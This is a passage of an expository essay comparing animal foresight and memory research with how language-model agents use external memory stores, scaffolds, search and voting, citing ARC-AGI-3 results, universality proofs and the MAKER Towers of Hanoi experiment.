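The rats' sequences also varied with what the animals wanted. Home appeared in them more than places where the rats had spent more time, and it appeared less when a rat was about to go somewhere else. This fits the anatomy that *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes, in which the hippocampus is connected with regions that carry signals about reward. But these rats could have their chocolate within seconds, and planning for a need that hasn't arisen yet is harder.

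According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can plan for a need they don't have yet. Other animals may prepare for the future, but only out of instinct or to satisfy a current need. If the hypothesis is right, motivation and planning are tightly joined in other animals, perhaps too tightly, because a well-fed animal could not plan for hunger. A close connection between the parts of a system doesn't guarantee much foresight.

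In *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) and rats*, Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) tested the hypothesis with thirst. They removed the water bottle while an animal was not thirsty and let it choose between a smaller and a larger amount of food. Eating made the animal thirsty, and they returned the bottle sooner if it had chosen the smaller amount. Two squirrel monkeys, which normally preferred more food, switched to the smaller amount, but the rats kept choosing the larger one.

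A western scrub-jay that has just eaten plenty of one food temporarily loses interest in it but still wants other foods. In one experiment, researchers fed jays one food before letting them store, and a second food before letting them recover their stores. A jay that followed its present appetite would store the second food, then be tired of it when it came back. After some experience, the jays stored more of the first food, which they would want later, even though they had just eaten their fill of it. The next-morning storing test did not put present and later appetites in conflict.

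Both experiments gave the animals repeated trials, so the animals may have learned from the results of earlier trials, as the jays in several other experiments may have. A monkey might learn that taking less food leads to a more comfortable afternoon without foreseeing thirst. Even so, the monkeys and jays acted against what they wanted most at the time. This counts against any version of the hypothesis in which present need dictates an animal's choices, though the stricter claim that no nonhuman animal anticipates a future need may survive. Only two monkeys were tested, and the rats' failure suggests that species differ.

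### What a bad result changes

If a jay keeps finding that one of its foods has gone bad or been stolen, it stores less of that food in future. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson argue in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that the gap between storing and recovery is too long for the bad result to act directly on storing, as an immediate punishment would. The jay seems to need some memory to connect storing with its result. What it learns when it recovers food then changes a decision about the future.

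In Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, the same neurons were involved in both learning and route-finding. When the researchers moved the home site, the neurons' firing sequences began to favour the new site. The rats didn't have to look up the change in a separate record, which a language-model agent must do to benefit from experience while the model's weights stay fixed.

Learning can also change how an animal decides. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) note that place-cell sweeps along the arms of a maze appear early in learning and soon disappear as deliberate choice gives way to habit. They reproduced this shift in simulated rats in a T-shaped maze. By the definition used here, a well-practised rat therefore shows less foresight than a beginner, although it may do better at the task.

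### Where the parts come apart

Clive Wearing, a musician, lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He forgets events within seconds and cannot imagine his future, yet he can still talk with people, play the organ and conduct a choir (Davies and Clayton, 2024, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*). A conductor has to anticipate the next bar, so Wearing kept this practised form of anticipation even though he lost the ability to think ahead about his own life.

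Patients with amnesia can still reason about events in some ways. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients how events might have gone differently, using tasks that did not require their own memories. The patients could take a complex event apart, change the order of what happened and find plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people. Damage outside the hippocampus can also impair imagination. A review by Mullally and Maguire mentions patients with frontal or parietal brain injuries who had trouble imagining scenes, although the precise reasons were unclear.

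Foresight may also be confined to one kind of problem. A scrub-jay has an inborn drive to hide things and will hide stones when no suitable food is available. Boyle and Brown suggest that memory for particular events may help some species find stored food and serve other purposes in others, but they stress that nobody has conclusively established any of its functions. A jay could therefore connect memory, appetite and learning closely when it stores food, and hardly at all when it does something else. However, the tool experiments with ravens and crows are evidence that some birds can prepare for more than one kind of task.

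But a failure outside an animal's usual domain is hard to interpret. Boyle and Brown give the example of gibbons, which did badly when they had to pick up a stick to pull food towards them. Gibbons' hands are poorly shaped for picking things up from the ground. When researchers put the objects at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as other apes.

### Three criteria for integration

Cuttlefish pass some tests of memory for past events even though they have no hippocampus. A useful criterion for integration should therefore be based on how memory, motivation and planning affect one another, regardless of where each is located.

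One such criterion is shared representations, meaning that the system plans with the same stored information it uses to remember and to find its way. Researchers can check this by changing the information and seeing whether the plans change too, as the rats' sequences did when the home site moved. If the planning part only receives a copy of what is in memory, the copy can go out of date, and the system will then plan badly even though its memory is correct.

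The system's goals should also come from within it. Pfeiffer and Foster decided where the chocolate would be, but they didn't have to instruct the rats to want it. A researcher can test this by changing the system's own state, for example by feeding it, while keeping its instructions the same or giving it none. If its priorities change, they depend at least partly on its own state. To show foresight as well, the system would have to prepare for a state it expects but is not yet in. The evidence that monkeys and jays do this is promising but limited.

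Finally, experience should leave a lasting change in the system that plans. To test this, one could let a plan fail, remove every outside reminder of the failure, and see whether the system then plans differently. Jays that store less of a food that keeps spoiling come close to passing. Clive Wearing would fail if the test depended on his remembering the event, but nobody would conclude that he isn't an agent. A person can fall well short on one criterion and still have goals and act on them, so the three criteria are better for comparing degrees of agency than for separating agents from non-agents.

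## Memory stores outside the model

Unlike a rat, a language-model agent with fixed weights has to look up what it has learned. On long jobs it looks in a memory store, so its performance depends heavily on what it saves there and what it retrieves.

### Writing to a store and reading from it

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, describe memory systems for agents in terms of two operations: writing, which determines what the system saves, and reading, which determines which saved text goes back into the context window. The saved text can be far larger than the window. In one of their experiments, it exceeded 320,000 lines, and each call used a small fraction of them.

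The scaffold, the model, or the designer can determine what gets stored. In the simplest arrangement, the scaffold records events automatically. Ark, a prototype programming agent described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), records each tool it runs, with the arguments and the output. It keeps this list only while running, so every new run starts with an empty memory unless somebody adds code to save the list to disk. In other systems, the model chooses what to store by producing a note that the scaffold saves. A designer can also set rules in advance, such as having the scaffold save a summary of every tenth step.

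Scaffolds also vary in how they read from the store. A scaffold may load the same file at the start of each session or search the store for keywords. It may also convert passages into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then fetch the passages closest in meaning to the current input. In many programming agents, the model requests a search through a tool call. In every case, the scaffold puts the text it finds into the prompt, and the model processes it like any other input.

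Compaction combines writing and reading, because the model's summary goes straight back into the context window. A cruder method, rolling truncation, just drops the oldest messages.

A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. Suppose the repair agent's summary says that all the tests pass but omits that one of them took forty seconds. If the user later complains that the program is slow, the useful detail is gone. Saving everything avoids this loss but makes the right detail harder to find. Fox and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with PRO-LONG, a scaffold that appends every action and its result to one log file. The model then searches the log with commands or short programs it writes, for example to find every point where the score changed.

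### From a finite automaton to a universal computer

The theory of computation describes exactly what a memory store can add to a machine. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads its input. It can't do tasks that require unlimited memory, such as checking whether an arbitrarily long text closes every bracket it opens.

A language model with any number of weights has a finite number of possible inputs if it accepts only inputs up to some maximum length. If it also always gives the same output for the same input, one could in principle list everything it does in a table. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that such a model is formally equivalent to a finite automaton.

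A Turing machine is a finite controller with an unlimited tape, which it reads and writes one square at a time. Its rules have the form

f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′)

When the machine is in state q and reads the symbol σ, it writes σ′, moves one square left or right according to m, and goes into state q′. A universal Turing machine can carry out any algorithm that is suitably described on its tape. Schuurmans chose U₁₅,₂, a very small one with 15 states and two symbols.

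He connected an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a store that links names to values, and simulated the machine like this:

1. The store holds a prompt for each of the 15 states, the contents of every tape square, and the current position on the tape. An entry called "op" holds the prompt to use next.
2. The program around the model fetches the prompt from "op" and inserts the symbol from the current square.
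3. The model produces a short line of instructions. For state A reading 0, the line is an instruction to write 0, move one square to the right and use the prompt for state B next.
4. The program picks the instructions out of the line by simple pattern matching and updates the store.
5. The cycle repeats until "op" contains the word "halt".

Schuurmans left the model's weights unchanged and restricted the surrounding program to operations a finite automaton could perform, so that the program could not supply the universality by itself. The Turing machine has 15 states and two symbols, which make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol it reads, so there are 29 different cases. He ran the model on all 29 without random token choice, and it produced the correct line every time. Each cycle therefore matches one step of the Turing machine, and by induction a run of any length matches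 too.

The proof assumes an unlimited store, which no real computer has. The construction also failed with some of the models Schuurmans tried. He couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" conditions, so he rewrote them all as plain "if, then".

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tried to do without the store. They saw the earlier proof's pattern matching as a weakness because it did some of the computation outside the model. Normally, a model's next token goes directly after the text in its window. In their method, the text can be longer than the window. The model reads the front of the text, its output goes at the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol. If the model only copied each symbol, the same text would keep passing through the window. By changing some symbols as they pass, the model can store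 information for the next round.

This procedure closely resembles a Lag system, a simple computer that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system matches the first few symbols of a text against a list of rules, adds the matching rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. Schuurmans and his two co-authors proved that a Lag system that looks at only two symbols at a time can simulate any Turing machine, provided some of its rules add two symbols so that the text can grow. They converted U₁₅,₂ into 2,027 such rules and wrote a single prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every one of them correctly. The result is far too slow to be a practical computer, because moving one square to the right on the simulated tape takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the text's length.

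The 2024 proof removes the separate store, but the system it describes still needs memory. The text can grow without limit, and most of it lies outside the window at any moment. Something other than the model has to hold the text and slide the window along it, though that job is small.

Little about agency follows from either proof. In the first, the model supplies 29 fixed responses, which a 29-row table could supply equally well. Schuurmans's prompts determine every step, and nothing in the system represents a future situation or has a goal of its own. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same idealised sense, but people don't call it an agent for that reason. Universality doesn't seem necessary for agency either, since a crow can choose the right tool for a later task without unlimited memory.

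The proofs show that a very simple loop with a memory store can get around the limit on how much a model can read in a single call. That limit is therefore no assurance that an agent can't carry out a long computation.

### Games without instructions

In Schuurmans's proofs, a person worked out in advance exactly what the memory should contain, but an agent at work has to find out for itself what is worth keeping. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a good test of this. The games come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few actions, but must discover what the actions do and what the goal is. Each game has several levels, and what the player learned on one level may or may not apply to the next. Twenty-five of the games are public, and ARC Prize keeps others private for official scoring.

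The score for a level is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a baseline number from human players. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. An agent that keeps forgetting how a game works has to experiment again, so it loses points even if it gets to the end.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of this to the scaffold. After every action, the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning, the text it produces before its answer and that users don't normally see. Later calls still included the past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. The scaffold also used rolling truncation, which removed the oldest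 messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI ran the public games again with a scaffold that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The model produced about a sixth as much output, reasoning less before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. OpenAI gives one score for both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

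François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted this kind of change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out scaffolds made specially for the benchmark but allowing general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that tests become harder to compare when each company uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

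### The same model with notes or with its full history

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested the next OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with two scaffolds, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives the scores on the games ARC Prize holds back, and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

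| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

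Astra's best scores were 62.7% with its notes and 99.9% with the adapter, but they come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. The adapter was cheaper at every setting. On the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and were more than three times as fast.

Astra wrote its notes with some care. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces. Others list planned moves in order, in a shorthand the model had made up for that game. But the notes evidently left out a lot that would have helped.

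TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, using the adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its own best score on the standard scaffold by 34 points. If the model produces no hidden reasoning at that setting, there is none to preserve, so the gain would have to come from the fuller conversation history and its compaction. This is a guess, because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

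TNW also corrects a comparison that it had published itself. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard scaffold, so the difference doesn't measure the progress from one model to the next, as many reports implied. With the standard scaffold, Astra's best score was 62.7%. That is still far above Sol's score, and a better store can't explain the improvement because both models used the same scaffold.

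*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a bigger gap, scoring 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard scaffold, 81.2%, so a model can score well with only its own notes.

### An added ability, or normal working conditions

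These results may mean that the store gave the model the ability to learn over hundreds of moves, or that the model already had this ability and the official scaffold was interfering with it.

OpenAI's account supports the second reading. The company trains its models to reason privately before they answer, with that reasoning kept in the conversation and long conversations summarised. A scaffold that discards the reasoning puts the model in conditions it was not trained for. Similarly, the gibbons did badly until researchers raised the objects to shoulder height, a change that did not make them cleverer.

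The gibbons carried their memories from one test to the other, but Astra would begin every move with no information about the game if the scaffold passed on neither notes nor history. Training can make a model good at using a record of its experience, but the scaffold still has to provide the record.

Fox and colleagues' experiments provide a cleaner test. Their comparison agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, the scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models. According to its post, OpenAI uses the retained reasoning and compaction settings in Codex, so at least the OpenAI model was already working under something like its normal conditions. Adding the complete log raised the average score on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The log was an extra, so restoring normal conditions can't easily explain the gain.

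The log helped most in games where the player can't work out the rules from the current board. In m0r0, a game of steering two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The agents did well with or without the log in games where the board showed nearly everything.

A complete record is not much use, however, without tools to search and analyze it. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the log but limited how the model could use it. With a tool that only displayed files, the model scored 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%. With the full set of tools it reached 41.2%. The same model with all its tools but no log had scored 24.0%, about the same as with the log and only the display tool.

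A capable model is also necessary. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) ran the PRO-LONG loop with several models in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*. In one run, Claude Opus 5 cleared all 183 levels of the public games and scored 99.95%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, cleared between 34 and 42 levels and never scored above 8.4%. Wu and colleagues decline to rank the runs because they also had different prompts and action limits, but those differences can hardly account for a gap of 90 points.

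Each reading is therefore right about part of the evidence. The jump for GPT-5.6 Sol looks largely like the removal of a handicap, while the gain from the log looks like a real addition, though one that only a model already good at searching files can use. The distinction hardly matters for a threshold defined by performance. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels with the adapter and maximum effort, while the same weights scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold.

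### Stored text and animal memory

Fox and colleagues also tested whether a log could help an agent use lessons from one game in the next. NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 moves. Their agents played the same dungeon five times in a row. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got that far would win. With GPT-5.6, the agent that kept its log was only slightly ahead in the first game. After five games, its best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the agent without a log. A best score can't fall with more attempts, so the gap between the two agents is better evidence of learning than the rise in either agent's score.

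In that sense the agent learned from dying, which a jay cannot do, but everything it learned was stored in a text file. The last criterion for integration requires experience to leave a lasting change in the system that plans. The agent meets this criterion if that system includes the file, but not if it is the model alone.

A second agent given a copy of the NetHack log would start with everything the first had recorded about the dungeon, whereas a crow that has learned which device takes a hook can't transfer its memory to another crow. Because agents' notes can be copied, ARC-AGI-3 runs have to start fresh. If agents could share them, the benchmark would no longer test how they cope with something new.

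People can also edit a file. If somebody changed a line in the agent's notes to say that the red tiles are safe, the next call would include that line as if the model had written it. The weights contain no memory of the original, so the agent would need another record to discover the change. It might check its notes against a complete log, but the same person could edit the log too.

Losing a file also differs from losing a memory. Fox and colleagues deleted everything GPT-5.5 had saved in its working folder after each call. The agent's score fell from 24.0% to 19.9% when it had no log, but barely changed when it had one, which they left in place. The model was unharmed, and restoring the files would have restored everything in them, whereas HM's surgeons could not give him back what they had removed. People who lost memory through damage to the hippocampus usually also had trouble imagining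 new scenes. A model with an empty notes file lacks the facts about its real job, but it can still write a detailed plan for an imaginary one.

These differences show that memory and planning are less closely connected in the agent than in the animal. They don't settle whether the file is part of the thinker, a question philosophers usually discuss using the example of Otto, a forgetful man who relies on a notebook.

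### Where stores fail

The obvious way to keep information is to leave everything in the context window. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, CL-Bench, on which this worked better than several dedicated memory systems. But models become less reliable as their input gets longer, a problem that Hong, Troynikov and Huber named "context rot" in 2025. OpenAI also says that a fuller window can slightly impair performance.

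Compaction keeps the context short by summarizing the conversation, and a poor summary does less damage when the agent can go back to the original. Fox and colleagues lowered the limit at which Codex compacts its conversation from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. Without a log, the agent got steadily worse as the limit came down. With a log, it scored 44.3% at the lower limit and 41.2% at the higher one, a difference small enough to be chance.

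An earlier agent built by Wu and colleagues had no such protection. It kept its memory as prose and summarised it repeatedly, reducing 2,416 entries to 106. The model once inferred from a bar on the screen that the number of moves was limited. The summary listed this guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" without the reasons for doubting it, and the agent relied on it from then on.

Their later agents kept a complete log, wrote small programs to analyse it, and took notes. They often rewrote the programs, usually keeping the general rules of the game and dropping the details of the level they had just finished. They added to the notes but never revised earlier sections. In one game, Opus 5 first wrote that the player's piece occupied two cells. In a later section it called this a mistake and said the piece occupied one cell, and in a section after that it went back to two. The first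 version was right, but all three sections stayed in the file, and neither claim was marked as withdrawn. The agent coped because it could check the log, whereas an agent with only the notes would have had to guess which section to believe.

The worst mistakes came from information that had once been correct. In m0r0, the action that brings the two blocks together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5 and brings them together again on level 6. In all three runs, Opus 5 applied the level 4 direction to level 5, where it was wrong. Searching the level 4 log couldn't have revealed the problem, because the direction was correct on that level.

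Two of the runs then rewrote their programs so that the direction had to be supplied each time, and on level 6 they found the right one within a few actions. The third run replaced the old value with the new one, used it on level 6 and was wrong again. That run still scored 99.95%, so the error had little effect on its score. None of the three runs ever listed the direction in its notes as something to check on each new level.

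## Planning supplied by search, decomposition and voting

In the repair agent, the model chose each step and wrote the plan, since a log of earlier moves doesn't determine the next one. Other scaffolds do part of this work. They may build and compare several options before the agent acts, split a long task into pieces small enough for one model call, or check each piece by asking the model the same question several times and counting the answers.

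### How a scaffold can plan for a model

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) defines search as building several competing continuations and comparing them before committing to one. Under this definition, picking an item from a menu doesn't count, and neither does trying something new after the first attempt fails.

In the Tree of Thoughts method, a program keeps a tree of partial solutions. Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8. The program prompts the model for possible first steps, and the model proposes 3 + 5 = 8 and 6 × 8 = 48. The program then calls the model again on each branch. The first branch leaves 6, 8 and 8, which cannot make 24. The second leaves 3, 5 and 48, and 48 ÷ (5 − 3) is 24. The model may also rate how promising each branch looks, but the program determines which branches to extend or drop. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic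 Search Problem* (2026) describes the model as a stateless component and the program as fully in control of the overall strategy.

Decomposition splits the task into steps. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of programming agents, reports that early systems had the model write an outline in ordinary language and then turn it into code. Later scaffolds tied the plan to the structure of the software project, or divided the work among several agents with different roles.

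A scaffold can also check the model's plan before each action. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), the scaffold executes an action only after confirming that the rest of the plan is valid from the current state. If the check fails, a search program can replace the whole plan. Each additional independent action can double the number of combinations to search, so the experiments capped each search at 2,048 states. Where no program can check an answer, the scaffold can call the model several times and take a vote.

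### A million moves without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In 2025, researchers at Apple gave the puzzle to reasoning models, which usually solved it with up to five or six disks. With more disks, their success rate soon fell to zero.

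Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk version with a scaffold called MAKER. It handles every move separately:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt containing the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a procedure for finding the next move.
2. The procedure has two parts. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.
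3. The model produces a move and the position that results from it.
4. The scaffold discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
5. The scaffold repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match.
6. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The effect of voting is easy to calculate if the votes are independent. Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Each vote then raises or lowers the right answer's lead by one, and voting stops when either answer leads by k votes.

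Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and switch every vote. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, so these are also the odds that the vote comes out right. As a probability,

P(one move is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

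The probability of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575, because every move has to be right. The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
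| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the number of model calls by only about a third. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

The method depends on keeping the steps small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model that got 99% of moves right would get all 1,000 right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the scaffold would need several such answers that matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the puzzle would then cost over 10,000 times as much as it does with one move per call.

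They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason privately before answering. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand on answers of normal length. The formula gives a lead of three votes at least a 95% chance of solving the puzzle for any error rate below about 1 in 270, so they set k to three. This required at least 3.1 million calls. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move, but using gpt-4.1-mini instead saved thousands of dollars.

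MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### When the votes are not independent

The calculation assumes that a model's mistakes are random, so a second call is unlikely to repeat the first call's mistake. This assumption mostly held. When Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 positions, it never made a mistake on the same position both times.

In the full run, however, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, so the right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In two of the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated the disk at the bottom of a peg as if it were at the top, so it moved disk 13 to the peg that had disk 2 on top. Both answers made this illegal move but placed disk 13 at opposite ends of the peg in the new position, so MAKER counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes, which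 probably helped the right answer win.

MAKER's filter reduced such shared mistakes by discarding long or badly formatted answers, treating both as signs of confusion. In one answer, the model took disk 2 to be free to move while disk 1 was still on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the procedure should leave only one, and reasoned in circles until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the overall error rate much, but the filter clearly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

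Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives the right result 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves more generally that, as votes are added, the chance of error falls towards zero if the votes are independent but stays above some minimum if their errors are correlated.

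Letting the agents discuss their answers might not fix this. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER's design to error-correcting methods from communications engineering, but leaves general debate among agents out of its theory because an agent's message can be persuasive and wrong.

### Executing a known plan

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out instructions reliably, separately from whether it can work out what to do. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as executing "a known plan".

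The plan for this puzzle is so complete that a short ordinary program could follow it without a model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the puzzle as a test of reliability over a long task. So the million moves are good evidence about execution but hardly any about planning.

The model may still have been able to plan. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the two-part procedure is what language models most often suggest when they aren't given a strategy. They also tried a more general version of MAKER on multiplication, in which some calls propose ways of splitting the problem and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit problems right. Multiplication is an easy case, since schoolbooks explain how to split it up. A task with no familiar method would be a more informative test. Meyerson and colleagues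 leave open which important tasks will be hard to split up this way.

### A search that one quick answer cannot replace

A scaffold can improve a model's results by searching. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves, assuming a standard conjecture, that a model that has to answer quickly sometimes cannot learn to do the same search by itself.

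Their example is finding a path through a network of one-way links. Many puzzles have this form. Each position is a point, each legal move is a link to another point, and solving the puzzle means getting from the start to the finish. The model has only one job, which is to look up whether there is a direct link from one given point to another. The scaffold does the rest by breadth-first search:

1. Mark the start as reached.
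2. For each newly reached point, ask the model about links to all the points not yet reached.
3. Mark any new points and repeat.
4. When a round finds nothing new, check whether the finish is marked.

With N points, this takes at most N² calls and about 3N bits of memory. For 1,000 points, that is up to a million calls, each with a trivial question, and less than 400 bytes of memory.

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The proof uses four classes of problems, each contained in the next:

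- AC⁰ contains problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The gates compute "and", "or" and "not", and their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Looking up a link is in AC⁰.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on, for example whether more than half are.
- L contains problems that an ordinary program can solve with very little working memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough for a few counters.
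- NL allows the same amount of memory, but the program may also guess, and it succeeds if some series of guesses would lead to a solution. It can look for a path by guessing the next point each time and remembering only where it is.

Path-finding with one-way links is NL-complete, which means that a very simple procedure, in AC⁰, can translate any problem in NL into a path-finding problem.

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce anything a transformer computes in a single pass. If a single pass could solve every path-finding problem, all of NL would therefore lie inside TC⁰. Researchers widely believe that NL does not lie inside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. A proof that NL is larger than L would be enough, but *Path Isolation and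 Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) still treats that question as open.

A little reasoning before the answer doesn't help, because the model stays inside TC⁰. Gai and his co-authors allow the model to write a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For 1,000 points, the table of links has a million entries. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the model may write some fixed multiple of 20 tokens. A TC⁰ circuit can check all possible texts of this length at once, because there are few enough of them.

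The theorem doesn't cover transformers that reason at greater length, which can carry out a search like this by themselves. Many current models write thousands of tokens before they answer. The theorem also concerns networks of unlimited size, and a large enough model could handle every network up to any given size. The result is narrower than the universality proofs for models with a memory store, but it has the advantage of comparing the same modest task with and without the scaffold.

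*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested five pretrained models on problems of increasing size, with reasoning switched off. At the largest size, at least one model could still reliably tell whether two points had a direct link, but none could reliably tell whether there was a path between them. The theorem would lead us to expect this. But Altabaa and colleagues warn that a theory can correctly predict a failure and still give the wrong reason for it. The TC⁰ theory correctly predicted the results on only four of their 17 tasks for pretrained models, mostly because the models failed at tasks that a TC⁰ circuit can do. A model may fail to find a path because its training never produced a suitable method, even though its layers could in principle carry one out.

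### Training a model to replace its scaffold

Gai and colleagues also tried to train the benefit of a scaffold into a model. They call a model with its scaffold the teacher. They train the student, a model of the same size, on written records of the teacher's work and then run it without the scaffold.

The first experiments used very small transformers, with about 680,000 weights. One task was to write 64 brackets of four types so that every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket in the right place. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Each task had one set of problems similar to those in training and one unfamiliar set. The unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles tended to need longer solutions.

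For Sokoban, one of the scaffolds was A* search. It keeps a queue of possible positions and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of moves made and estimated moves remaining. From that position, it tries only the two moves to which the model gives the highest probability. This teacher, the model combined with the search, solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones.

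On both tasks, they also used a scaffold that backtracks. After the model proposes a step, a checker estimates the chance of still reaching a valid solution, and the scaffold may undo the step if that chance has dropped.

The students performed worse than both kinds of teacher. Those that learned from scratch did worse than the original model without a scaffold, while those that started as copies of that model stayed close to its level. Giving them twenty times as many records barely helped.

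The gap narrowed when Gai and colleagues used larger students. With the backtracking scaffold, the largest Sokoban students overtook the teacher. With A* search, no student caught up, but the gap fell from 65 percentage points for the smallest to 13 for the largest.

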